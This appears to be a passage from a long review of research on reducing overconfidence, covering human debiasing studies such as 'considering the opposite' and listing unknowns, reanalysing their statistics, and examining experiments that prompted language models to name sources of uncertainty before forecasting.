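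If people were only taking a hint, a more obvious hint should work at least as well. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) made this comparison in *Considering the opposite*, using two experiments, with 150 participants. One looked at people's tendency to judge new evidence on a social issue more favourably when it supports their own view. The other looked at how people test a first impression of someone's personality, which they often do by looking for signs that it is right.

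In two experiments, researchers told some participants to consider the opposite, gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did, even though that instruction made it clearer what the experimenters wanted.

Lord and colleagues think these biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current belief. Telling people to be fair doesn't give them any such possibility, and most people probably think they are being fair already. Koriat and colleagues cite similar results on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. Neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it, but having them write a short explanation of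 an outcome that had not happened reduced it greatly.

These experiments measured bias rather than confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration. They also don't show how considering the opposite changes someone's thinking. A person who has argued both sides might settle on a view between them, or might feel confused and hedge by picking the middle of the scale. On a two-choice question, either reaction would move their answer towards 50%, the response that became more common in Koriat and colleagues' first experiment.

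Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, avoided this problem by using events with more than two possible outcomes. In their example, a special-education pupil joins an ordinary class, and the pupil's schoolwork may improve, stay the same or get worse. One group of people might explain why it could improve and then why it could stay the same. Another group might explain why it could get worse and then why it could stay the same. If people compromise between the two outcomes they explained, the first group will make the more hopeful prediction. If they default to the middle of the scale, both groups will predict no change, without much confidence. If the exercise makes them think through further outcomes, both groups will settle fairly confidently on whichever outcome is easiest to imagine.

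Hirt and Markman concluded from three experiments that people did think through further outcomes. Explaining a second outcome reduced bias even when it was not the opposite of the first, but the effect depended on how plausible the second outcome seemed. However, Axt and To (2024) still list increased uncertainty as one of the suggested mechanisms in their review of ways to reduce bias, *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*

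Later experiments applied the technique to practical judgements, with mixed results. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, found that experts were less influenced by an anchor (a number they had seen before making an estimate) if they listed arguments against it. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2016), in *Giving Reasons Pro Et Contra as a Debiasing Technique*, asked 239 judges in Swedish municipal courts how far a witness's earlier conviction affected his credibility. Giving reasons for and against had a small positive effect. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people who had seen a high anchor put the chance of using a supplier again at 73.5%, while those who also considered the opposite put it at 68.2%. The difference was significant only on a one-sided test, and ratings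 of the supplier's service barely changed.

A premortem applies the same idea to plans. Before a project starts, the people involved imagine that it has failed and write down why. Research on explanation suggests that this makes failure seem more likely. In an early experiment that Hirt and Markman describe, people read psychiatric case histories and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as contributing to the Peace Corps. They then rated that event as more likely, although they knew it was hypothetical. Explanation can also make people more optimistic, since those who explained their own imagined success at an anagram task expected to do better at it.

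A premortem should therefore lower people's confidence in good plans as well as bad ones. It helps them tell the two apart only if it lowers their confidence in bad plans more.

### A second estimate

Looking for mistakes can also improve the answer itself. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half then saw their first estimates again and were told to assume that each was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a second estimate. The others simply estimated again.

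Herzog and Hertwig averaged each person's two estimates and compared the result with the first estimate. Averaging reduced the error by 4.1% for the students who assumed they were wrong and by 0.3% for those who only repeated the task. Averaging with another person's estimate, chosen at random, reduced it by 7.1%.

The second estimates were not reliably better than the first, so the gain came from averaging. Let the first estimate miss the true date by $e$ years and the second by $f$ years, with positive numbers for dates that are too late. The average misses by $(e+f)/2$. If $e$ is positive, the average beats the first estimate whenever

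$$-3e < f < e.$$

If the true date is 1800 and someone first estimates 1810, a second estimate of 1780 is twice as far out, but the average of the two is 1795, only five years out. When the second estimate errs in the other direction, it can be almost three times as far out as the first and the average will still be closer than the first estimate. Students' two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date 13.6% of the time when they assumed they were wrong, and 7.9% of the time when they just estimated again.

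Critics who reanalysed the data dispute that the special instruction was needed. Herzog and Hertwig measured each student's median improvement over the 40 questions, which is automatically zero for anyone who repeats most of their first answers. The critics found no difference between the two groups when they used measures that do not depend on how often people repeat their answers. Herzog and Hertwig later published a reply defending the method.

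Whichever side is right, the experiment can't show better calibration, because nobody said how confident they were. More accurate estimates reduce overconfidence if confidence stays the same. But thinking about a question twice may also make someone surer of the answer, and if their confidence rises more than their accuracy, they become more overconfident even though their estimates have improved.

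### Long lists

Asking for more reasons can do harm. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) studied hindsight bias using an account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. A control group read the account without an outcome and listed nothing.

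The first experiment had 56 students. The control group estimated a 55% chance of winning for the side it was asked about. Students who had listed two ways the losing side could have won gave that side a 45% chance. Those asked for ten gave it only 24%, although they had spent longer thinking of them.

In the second experiment, 79 students judged the side that had won instead. Those who knew the outcome said what probability they would have given it if they hadn't known:

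| | Probability of the reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Outcome unknown | 48.3% |
| Outcome known, no thoughts listed | 58.2% |
| Outcome known, two thoughts | 54.3% |
| Outcome known, ten thoughts | 68.0% |

The ten-point gap between the first two rows is ordinary hindsight bias, and asking for ten thoughts doubled it. Asking for two may have reduced it, but that group's 54.3% was not significantly different from either 58.2% or 48.3%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that long lists do harm than that short ones help. It was also small, with about 20 students in each group.

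Sanna and colleagues think that students who found it hard to think of ways the Gurkhas could have won concluded that there were probably not many. Students asked for ten thoughts rated the task much harder than those asked for two (a median of 6 against 3 on a seven-point scale). Rated difficulty correlated with judged probability at 0.78, but this figure pools the two groups, so part of it only reflects the difference between them.

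Better evidence comes from *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, which used a facial movement to change how much effort people felt. People who contracted their brow muscles while considering alternative outcomes rated the known outcome as more likely than people who did not.

The number of reasons requested therefore matters. Koriat and colleagues asked for every reason people could find but set no quota, so people could stop when they ran out. They wrote about three per question. Sanna and colleagues' first group had a quota of ten and managed 6.7 on average, so most of them must have noticed that they were running out. But difficulty finding reasons doesn't always backfire. Many of Koriat and colleagues' participants struggled to find even one reason against their answer, and calibration in that group still improved.

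The difficulty of finding objections can also be a useful clue to whether an answer is right. If right answers are harder to argue against than wrong ones, people who struggle to find objections have some reason to be more confident, and their confidence should better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But ten objections are hard to find for almost any answer, so asking for ten could raise confidence in wrong answers too. Sanna and colleagues asked about only one war, so their results can't show whether difficulty helps people make this distinction.

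The effect of listing alternatives also depends on why people think the task is difficult. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003) describes two experiments, on the 2000 US presidential election and a college football game, in which people listed 4 or 12 other ways the event could have turned out. Asking for 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was reversed.

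## People asked to list missing information

Arguing against an answer makes people use facts they already have. People may also be overconfident because they have not noticed that they lack relevant facts, and searching for counterarguments may not help them notice.

### Causes left out of a diagram

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start (described in *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) plus "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch.

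Other students saw a version with three of the six branches missing. If they had noticed the gap, they would have given "all other problems" everything that the first group gave to the missing branches. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. These are the percentages of failures that each group put under "all other problems":

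| Group and missing branches | Full tree | Branches missing | Should have been | Share of the gap made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 | 41% |

The instructions warned everyone that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", but the warning made little difference when people couldn't see what was missing. In a follow-up study, people who saw the shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

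Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That conclusion seems harsh, since on the same tree the mechanics closed 41% of the gap and the students 16%, though only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by shortened trees, but they still didn't adjust fully.

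### How an unknown should change confidence

Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) propose in *Known Unknowns* that this kind of neglect is a major cause of overconfidence. They call a variable unknown evidence if a person doesn't know its value but should change their confidence on learning it. Their main example is the belief, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein wasn't cooperating with weapons inspectors, and most American observers didn't know why. He might have been hiding weapons, or he might have wanted his enemies to think he had some. Noticing that gap gives an observer a reason to be less sure, even without new facts about the weapons.

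A reason for the rejected answer favours one side. An unknown could turn out to favour either, so noticing one should move confidence towards what a person would say if they knew nothing, which is $1/n$ for a question with $n$ options. Walters and colleagues don't write this as a formula, but a simple version is

$$p = \frac{1}{n} + w\left(s - \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where $s$ is the confidence that the known evidence would give on its own, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the person notices more gaps. If the known evidence suggests 90% on a two-choice question, a weight of 0.5 brings confidence down to 70%.

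A list of unknowns helps people find their wrong answers only if $w$ shrinks more on those answers than on the right ones.

### Unknowns that people mention unprompted

Walters and colleagues first looked for a correlation. They gave 134 students at the University of Colorado ten two-choice questions, such as whether Andrew Jackson or Franklin Pierce was president first. On three of the questions, the students also typed any reasons that made them more or less confident, and later rated each reason from 1 (completely known) to 7 (completely unknown). One reason at the unknown end was "I do not know much about andrew jackson". A typical known reason was that Jackson was among the best presidents and the best ones came first.

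On those three questions, the students averaged 67.4% confidence and 62.2% accuracy. Students whose reasons were more about unknowns were less overconfident. For each extra point on the seven-point scale, average confidence was 3.1 percentage points lower and overconfidence was 3.8 percentage points lower. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

Two judges who didn't know the hypothesis also rated how strongly each student's reasons favoured the chosen answer. This balance of evidence explained only 2% of the variation in confidence by itself, and 15% when the ratings of unknowns were added. The balance did not predict overconfidence, which counts against the view that people are overconfident because they favour evidence for their own answer.

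As Walters and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that thinking about unknowns lowers confidence. People who already feel unsure may explain their doubt by mentioning what they don't know.

A second analysis used each answer separately instead of each student's average. With each extra point on the scale, confidence was 3.7 points lower and accuracy was 3.3 points higher, both significant differences. Overconfidence was therefore 7.0 points lower, but people were less sure of the answers that were more likely to be right, which casts doubt on the idea that unknowns help people spot their mistakes. Walters and colleagues did not predict the rise in accuracy.

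The pattern may come from the choice of questions. There were only three, and the same pattern would appear if the one that prompted the most talk of unknowns happened to be easy. The regression, as described, accounts for each student answering three times but not for differences in difficulty between questions. The sample instructions in the appendix also tell students to give a 7 to something they know, which reverses the scale in the main text, so the researchers presumably flipped the ratings before analysing them.

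### Listing two unknowns per question

The next study tested the instruction to list missing information. Walters and colleagues recruited 254 people through a subject pool at the University of California, Los Angeles, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Everyone got eight general knowledge questions with four options each. People in one group just answered and stated their confidence.

A second group also had to write down "two pieces of missing information or two unknown factors" that would help settle the question. The instructions gave "I don't know what a CX-5 is" as a possible unknown for a question about which of four cars has the largest engine. Asked which country has the highest life expectancy, one participant wrote "what are the economic conditions in Greece".

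The remaining group considered the alternative, by writing two reasons in favour of an option they had rejected. Someone who had chosen Finland in the life expectancy question wrote that Singapore might be right because it has a high average income. These are the results, in per cent for confidence and accuracy and in points for overconfidence:

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
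| No list | 61.1 | 37.6 | 23.5 |
| Two unknowns | 56.8 | 41.3 | 15.5 |
| Two reasons for an alternative | 61.4 | 44.2 | 17.2 |

Overconfidence was 8.0 points lower in the group that listed unknowns than in the group that listed nothing, a significant difference (p = .01). Only 4.3 of those points came from lower confidence. The other 3.7 came from higher accuracy, and the difference in accuracy was not significant. Walters and colleagues had predicted that listing unknowns would lower confidence without changing which answers people chose. If they were right, the 3.7 points came from chance differences between the groups, and listing unknowns reduced overconfidence by less than a fifth.

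By contrast, considering the alternative did not change confidence but raised accuracy by 6.6 points (p = .01), presumably because it led some people to a better answer. Walters and colleagues had expected a similar result from the experiment by Koriat and colleagues, though they misquote it, reporting people's average confidence after listing reasons as their accuracy.

The abstract of *Known Unknowns* describes listing unknowns as more effective than considering the alternative. In this study, the difference between the two techniques fell just short of significance for confidence (p = .052), and the overconfidence scores of 15.5 and 17.2 were too close to tell apart. Someone who mainly wants right answers would prefer considering the alternative.

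The comparison rules out the explanation that extra writing or a hint of doubt is enough to lower confidence. Both groups wrote two short statements per question, and both instructions hinted that the answer might be wrong, so confidence should have fallen in both groups if either were enough.

Participants also had a financial incentive to state their confidence honestly. Two of them, drawn at random, could each win $14 per right answer and up to $100 more for a low Brier score, for a maximum of $212. Walters and colleagues explained the Brier score to all participants but did not publish each group's average. Those averages would have shown whether the fall in confidence made up for accuracy being lower than in the group that considered the alternative.

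The questions were also hard, with accuracy of 37.6% when guessing would give 25%, so the hard-easy effect may have made listing missing information look more helpful than it is. Walters and colleagues designed another study to check whether listing does more than lower confidence in general.

### Overconfident subjects and the rest

This study used two-choice questions from nine subjects, including atomic weights, film revenues and the distance of cities from Kansas City. The researchers picked 45 at random from a database of 778,169, so they could not have favoured trick questions. They used an online panel of 250 adults with an average age of 49. Everyone answered ten questions in the ordinary way and then ten more while listing either unknowns or reasons for the alternative:

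| List in the second half | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 67.8% → 62.8% | 62.3% → 62.0% | 5.5 → 0.8 |
| Reasons for the alternative | 68.0% → 66.0% | 63.5% → 62.6% | 4.5 → 3.4 |

This time the whole improvement came from lower confidence, as Walters and colleagues had predicted. Overconfidence almost disappeared among the people who listed unknowns.

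The list always came in the second half, so people may have become less confident for another reason, such as tiredness or a growing sense that the questions were hard. Comparing the two groups controls for this, because both did the halves in the same order. Confidence fell by 3.0 points more in the unknowns group than in the alternatives group (p = .01). Overconfidence fell by 3.6 points more, but this difference was not significant (p = .16). If the true difference is 3.6 points, this design would need about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

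Walters and colleagues then divided the nine subjects into two kinds. People were overconfident about four of them (presidents, calories in food, calories in drinks and atomic weights) and well calibrated or underconfident about the other five. The researchers sorted the subjects using the first-half answers of the people who would later consider the alternative. This was a sensible precaution, because some of the overconfidence in a group's worst subjects is due to chance, and the group would probably do better on them next time without any help.

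In the four overconfident subjects, listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. In the other five it moved from −2.6 to −3.9, a change that could easily be chance. Subtracting a constant from everyone's confidence would not have done this. The last row here takes 5 points, the average fall in confidence, off the first-half figures, and the last column averages the size of the gaps over the nine subjects:

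| | Four overconfident subjects | Five other subjects | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 15.3 | −2.6 | 8.2 |
| List of unknowns | 6.8 | −3.9 | 5.2 |
| No list, minus 5 points throughout | 10.3 | −7.6 | 8.8 |

If the results are taken at face value, listing missing information improved calibration, whereas lowering confidence uniformly would have made it slightly worse. This is the best evidence so far that "consider the unknowns" does more than make people less confident.

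The evidence that the effect differs between the two kinds of subject is not strong. A significant change in one kind and no significant change in the other doesn't show that the two changes differ. The test for that is the interaction, the difference between the two changes, which was 7.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 14.8 and a p-value of .063, slightly above the usual threshold of .05. The interval for the five other subjects also includes a harmful effect of about 6 points.

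The abstract's claim that the list "selectively reduced confidence" has a further problem, because the analysis used overconfidence, which also changes when people get more or fewer questions right. A 5-point drop in confidence in every subject would still produce the published figures if accuracy happened to rise by 3.5 points in the four overconfident subjects and fall by 3.7 points in the other five. Each of these accuracy figures comes from roughly 540 to 670 answers, so the change between two of them has a standard error of about 3 points. Neither shift would be surprising by itself, but both happening together in those directions is less likely, as the p-value of .063 reflects.

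The response scale could also produce a selective effect without any insight on people's part. Nobody could go below 50% on a two-choice question, so people who were already guessing had no room to become less confident. If everyone moves towards 50% by the same proportion, as in the formula above with a smaller $w$, confidence falls most where it was highest. The average in this study fell from 67.8% to 62.8%, which is 28% of the way to 50%. The same proportional fall would take an answer given with 90% confidence down to 79%, but one given with 60% only to 57%. People may well have been more confident to begin with in the subjects where they were overconfident, in which case a fixed rule would reproduce at least some of the pattern.

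Even a real difference between subjects would only show that people can tell which subjects they know badly, not which of their answers are wrong. Walters and colleagues report no measure of discrimination in any of the three studies. They posted their data with *Known Unknowns*, so another researcher may be able to calculate AUROCs and Brier scores for the published experiments. The same data could show whether confidence fell more in the overconfident subjects. A repeat of the study would need about 275 people listing unknowns, instead of 121, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 7.2 points.

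*How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence*, an article by one of the researchers on the business school's website, INSEAD Knowledge, makes a stronger claim than the study. It says that listing unknowns reduced confidence only in overconfident subjects, while playing devil's advocate had an equal effect in both kinds, and it warns that playing devil's advocate can therefore make people underconfident. But in the study, considering the alternative had no significant effect on overconfidence in either kind of subject, so there is little sign that it caused underconfidence.

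### Gaps that people can recognise

People can list only the unknowns they are able to think of. Walters and colleagues illustrate this with an analyst who has to judge whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. If she asks herself whether Iraq has enriched uranium and realises that she doesn't know, that is a known unknown. If she knows that a bomb needs enriched uranium but doesn't think of it until someone asks what information is missing, it is what they call a retrievable unknown. If she has never learned that bombs need enriched uranium, it is an unretrievable unknown, and asking her what is missing won't lead her to list it.

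This suggests that the instruction should reduce misplaced confidence only in people with enough expertise to recognise the gaps, though the three studies did not test this. Trivia questions require very little expertise, while a diagnosis or an investment decision requires much more. For example, one participant answering a question about fuel economy listed "I don't know the size of the engines of these cars", which requires knowing only that bigger engines tend to use more fuel.

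If the prediction is right, the method is likely to be weakest for beginners, who may need it most. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026), brief information about a medical subject made people substantially overconfident. In the experiment where they could choose when to stop gathering information, those with more knowledge were no more accurate. People who have just learned a few symptoms would struggle to list the ones they haven't learned.

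The fault tree results only partly fit the prediction. Mechanics overlooked fewer of the missing causes than students did, but neither group was asked to list what was missing. Experts who think of the gaps unprompted have fewer left to find when asked. The instruction may therefore most help people between novices and experts, who know enough to recognise a gap but don't usually look for one.

In an organisation, the person making a judgment may not be the one who can recognise what information is missing. Browning (2019), in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects*, argues that managers could have known about many of the surprises that disrupt projects. Investigations of space shuttle disasters, train derailments and cost overruns often find that someone working on the project knew the crucial fact, but it never reached the people in charge. A manager writing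 a list alone wouldn't uncover that fact, but might do so by asking the staff.

Walters and colleagues also distinguish specific unknowns from general ones. Before a football game, a fan may not know specific things, such as whether the starting quarterback is fit to play, or more general things, such as how the two teams' attacks and defences match up. Walters and colleagues say it isn't clear which kind affects confidence more.

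Specific unknowns look more useful than general ones for finding wrong answers. "I don't know much about cars" is equally true of every question about cars, so it gives a person no reason to doubt one answer more than another. "I don't know what a CX-5 is" matters only for questions that include a CX-5. The instruction asked for exactly two unknowns on every question, even those people were sure about, so people couldn't use the number of gaps to decide which answers to doubt and had to judge how much each gap mattered. However, a quota of two avoids the problem that Sanna and colleagues found with long lists.

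### Research since 2017

There is more evidence that people neglect missing information than that asking them to list it helps. *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024) compared people who made a recommendation after seeing all the relevant information with people who saw only half of it. Those who saw half were more confident, at 71% of the scale against 65%. Some of them then saw the rest, and their confidence fell from 71% to 67%. The measure was exploratory, and half of the information may have favored one recommendation more clearly than all of it did. In that case, the balance of known evidence would explain the higher confidence, and Walters and colleagues wanted an alternative to that explanation.

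Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, suggest a different explanation for overconfidence: people are aware of their own ignorance but can't work out how to allow for it. The paper concerns estimates of uncertain quantities, where people spread probability over many possible values, so this explanation may not apply to trivia with two options. If it does, people need help turning a sense of ignorance into a number more than they need help noticing their ignorance. Listing unknowns could still lower their confidence, but only by nudging them to give lower numbers.

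Walters and colleagues hoped that the technique would extend to estimates of quantities, such as the cost of an advertising campaign, because "consider the alternative" makes little sense for them. People's ranges for such quantities are usually too narrow. Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2023), in *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision*, tried several ways to widen them. Two methods that made people think further after a first estimate, by imagining bets or counterfactuals, were not very effective. Multiplying the width of the first range and then asking people to estimate again within the wider one worked better. They did not test a list of unknowns, but the result suggests that asking people to reflect more can help less than widening their range for them.

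Techniques for reducing overconfidence can also fail when other researchers test them more carefully. Earlier work had suggested that people become less overconfident if they give a probability for every possible outcome, instead of only for the one they predict. Hu and Simmons (2023) ran ten new studies of predictions about sports and other people's preferences, removing flaws that they thought made the earlier results hard to interpret. Contrary to their expectations, the exercise usually made people more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed.

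Nobody seems to have retested "consider the unknowns" in a similar way. Product on Purpose's *Consider the Unknowns*, an entry in a library of instructions for AI agents, includes a June 2026 review of the evidence that found no independent replication of the exact prompt. Its conclusion that the effect is selective still relies on the single interaction with a p-value of .063.

The library nevertheless turns the technique into a procedure for an AI agent. The agent states a judgment and its confidence in it, lists the unknowns, assesses how much each one matters and whether anyone could find it out, and then states its confidence again. The instructions set no quota of unknowns and allow confidence to stay about the same if it already accounted for them. Both changes could reduce hedging, because an agent that is rightly confident doesn't have to invent doubts or lower its confidence. But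 Product on Purpose warns that all the evidence is about people. In its worked example, the agent judges whether a competitor is a real threat, and its confidence falls from about 80% to between 50% and 55%. The competitor is fictional, so neither number can be checked against an outcome.

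## Models asked to name sources of uncertainty before a forecast

No published experiment seems to have given language models the instruction that Walters and colleagues gave people and then measured both calibration and discrimination. The closest is *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which compared 38 prompts, including one that asked models to list missing information before giving a probability.

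One study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting. One question asked whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy in 2024, and another asked whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier. The questions resolved in December 2024. The models' training data ended by July 2024 and the prompts contained no news, so the models had no access to the outcomes. The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. The other 37 prompts added to it or reworded it.

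A 30% forecast means 70% confidence that the answer is no, so a forecast's distance from 50% measures the model's confidence. Forecasts made with the control prompt were 13.4 points from 50% on average, for an average confidence of 63.4%.

### Five prompts about doubt

The prompt closest to "consider the unknowns" is called Explicit Uncertainty Sources. It had the model list three types of uncertainty before predicting: data uncertainty ("What key information is missing or unclear?"), model uncertainty ("What aspects of your reasoning might be flawed?"), and scenario uncertainty ("What unexpected events could change the outcome?").

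The question about data is almost the same as Walters and colleagues' request. The question about reasoning is a request for self-criticism, and the question about unexpected events concerns things that may not have happened yet, which nobody could know. If the prompt had worked, it would have been hard to say which question was responsible.

Four other prompts are more distant relatives:

- Premortem had the model look back from a year later, first on a world where the event had happened and then on one where it had not. For the latter it asked, "What chain of events and factors prevented this outcome?" People who run a premortem imagine only failure, so this version is closer to Koriat and colleagues' reasons for and against each answer.
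- Metacognition told the model to reflect on how it had reached its prediction and "consider if anything was overlooked". That might lead a model to look for missing facts, but it could also reply with just a number.
- Self-Critique had the model explain its reasoning, review it "to identify any potential errors or omissions", and revise the answer if it found a mistake.
- The overconfidence warning read, "Be cautious of overconfidence by carefully considering uncertainties in your prediction." The model did not have to name any uncertainties, so this is the hint without the list.

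The table also includes two prompts that have nothing to do with doubt. Deep Breath told the model to take a deep breath before forecasting. Question Paraphrasing had it rephrase the question, then answer with reasons. A negative change in Brier score is an improvement:

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 |
| Explicit Uncertainty Sources | −0.005 | 14.2 |
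| Premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Metacognition | −0.005 | 14.9 |
| Self-Critique | −0.004 | 16.5 |
| Overconfidence warning | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Deep Breath | −0.005 | 14.6 |
| Question Paraphrasing | −0.008 | 16.5 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. For Explicit Uncertainty Sources, the p-value is .774 after a correction for testing 37 prompts at once.

Listing uncertainties moved the models' forecasts slightly away from 50% on average, whereas hedging should have moved them towards it. Only two of the 37 prompts produced a smaller average distance from 50% than the control. Even the explicit warning about overconfidence didn't make the models more cautious on average.

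The Deep Breath prompt came with an apparent improvement of 0.005 in the Brier score, the same as the prompt to list uncertainties. Rephrasing the question, a neutral task that would make a good control for listing uncertainties, came with a slightly larger gain, though that prompt also asked for reasons. These results don't suggest that naming uncertainties helped the models more than other additions to the prompt did.

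### What the experiment can rule out

An effect that isn't significant may still be real, so the margin of error matters. Schoenegger and colleagues took the difference in Brier score between each prompt and the control for the same model and question, then fitted a regression that allowed for differences between questions and between models. For Explicit Uncertainty Sources, the estimate was 0.927 standard errors below zero. The standard error is therefore about

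$$\frac{0.005}{0.927} \approx 0.0054,$$

and a rough 95% interval is

$$-0.005 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0054 \approx -0.016 \text{ to } +0.006.$$

That range runs from slight harm at the top to an improvement at the bottom of about 7% (about 0.015) on the models' average Brier score of 0.216, which would be worth having. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that recalibrating bots' forecasts on yes-or-no questions improved their Brier score by 0.016. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a gain about as large as the one from recalibration. A gain of 0.037, which Koriat and colleagues saw when people listed reasons, is unlikely.

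A study with an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.005 would need about 900 questions instead of 100.

Schoenegger and colleagues also planned a simpler test, which doesn't account for the four models answering the same questions. In that test, Explicit Uncertainty Sources improved the Brier score by 0.010, twice as much as in the main test (p = .061, or .151 after correction). But nearly every prompt looks 0.004 or 0.005 better in the simpler test, including Deep Breath, which improved the score by 0.009. The choice of test therefore changes the estimate by about as much as the effect found in the main test, and neither test distinguishes the effect of listing uncertainties from that of Deep Breath.

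Three prompts beat the control in the simpler test after correction, but none had a significant effect in the main analysis. Two of them asked how often similar events happen, and the third, Step-Back, asked for a general principle that could guide the forecast.

### Not much overconfidence to remove

The control forecasts were already close to 50%. Some simple algebra shows how little a model could have gained by hedging more.

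Let $d$ be a forecast's distance from 50%, and let $s$ be 1 if the forecast was on the right side of 50% and −1 if it was on the wrong side. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = 0.25 + \overline{d^2} - \overline{s\,d},$$

where the bars mean averages over all forecasts. Being far from 50% costs something every time, and pays only when the forecast is on the right side.

Control forecasts had a mean of 45.3% and a standard deviation of 18.5 points, so $\overline{d^2}$ is $0.185^2 + 0.047^2$, or about 0.036. The control's Brier score must have been about 0.22, judging from the average over all prompts and the average difference from the control. That makes $\overline{s\,d}$ about 0.066. Suppose a prompt multiplied every distance by the same number $k$. The score would be

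$$0.25 + 0.036k^2 - 0.066k,$$

which is lowest when $k$ is about 0.9, and even then the improvement is less than 0.001. Pulling all the forecasts towards 50% by the same proportion could hardly have helped.

In Walters and colleagues' first test of listing unknowns, people were very overconfident without the list, so simply lowering their confidence was bound to help. The model experiment provides little evidence about whether listing unknowns would help a model that is as overconfident as those people were. It is a somewhat better test of whether the list gives a model new information about which forecasts to trust, and any such benefit was too small to detect.

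The same formula helps explain why Bayesian Reasoning, one of the two prompts that did significant harm, worsened the Brier score by 0.030. The prompt instructed models to start from a prior probability and update it with each new piece of information. The resulting forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 points, which puts $\overline{d^2}$ at about 0.063. That is an increase of 0.027, which accounts for nearly all of the worsening. The models made bolder forecasts but were no better at picking the right side. The other harmful prompt, which asked for five candidate answers and a choice of the best, worsened the score by 0.033.

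For Explicit Uncertainty Sources, $\overline{d^2}$ was 0.035, very slightly lower than the control's, even though the average distance was higher. This means fewer forecasts were very near 50% and fewer were near 0% or 100%. Listing sources of uncertainty may have made the most extreme forecasts a little less extreme, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

The scoring used by Schoenegger and colleagues has other limits. They report Brier scores without splitting them into calibration and discrimination, so a gain in one could hide a loss in the other. They also didn't keep the answers fixed, so a prompt could change the score by moving a forecast from 45% to 55%, which switches the answer from no to yes.

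The questions may also have been a poor match for the technique. On every question, a model with no access to news lacks information about what happened after its training data ended. Naming that gap can't help identify which forecasts to doubt, and the same is true of the general unknowns that some quiz-takers listed.

### Combined prompts and reasoning models

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and compared the control with 18 longer prompts. Some combined the more successful prompts from the first study, some came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt tools, and some from earlier papers on forecasting. None of the combinations included Explicit Uncertainty Sources.

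No prompt significantly improved the Brier score. The largest improvement was 0.009, from a prompt combining base rates, pros and cons, imagined scenarios and the premortem (p = .985 after correction). A prompt with only the premortem and imagined scenarios made the score 0.004 worse.

One of the borrowed prompts resembles the table of reasons that Koriat and colleagues had people fill in. The model had to list reasons why the answer might be no and reasons why it might be yes, and rate the strength of each. After giving a first probability, it had to evaluate whether it was "excessively confident or not confident enough" and consider anything it had missed. The score was also 0.004 worse with this prompt, a change well within the margin of error.

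Only one prompt had a significant effect, and it made the score worse by 0.023. That prompt, written by superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments), had the model work out odds under several related conditions.

Schoenegger and colleagues say the effects were largely the same with reasoning models included. A request to think about uncertainty may add less for these models because they already reason before they answer. The second study tested the combined prompts on the same 100 questions as the first. This should have favored the combined prompts, because their components had already done well on those questions, but they did not beat the control.

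### Forecasting since 2024

Forecasting systems have improved a lot since these experiments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of every language model on ForecastBench. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

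Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison sets AI systems against old human forecasts, made in 2024. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the questions taken from prediction markets, for which entrants receive the current market price, and found no entrant that reliably beat that price after allowing for the number of entrants tested (527).

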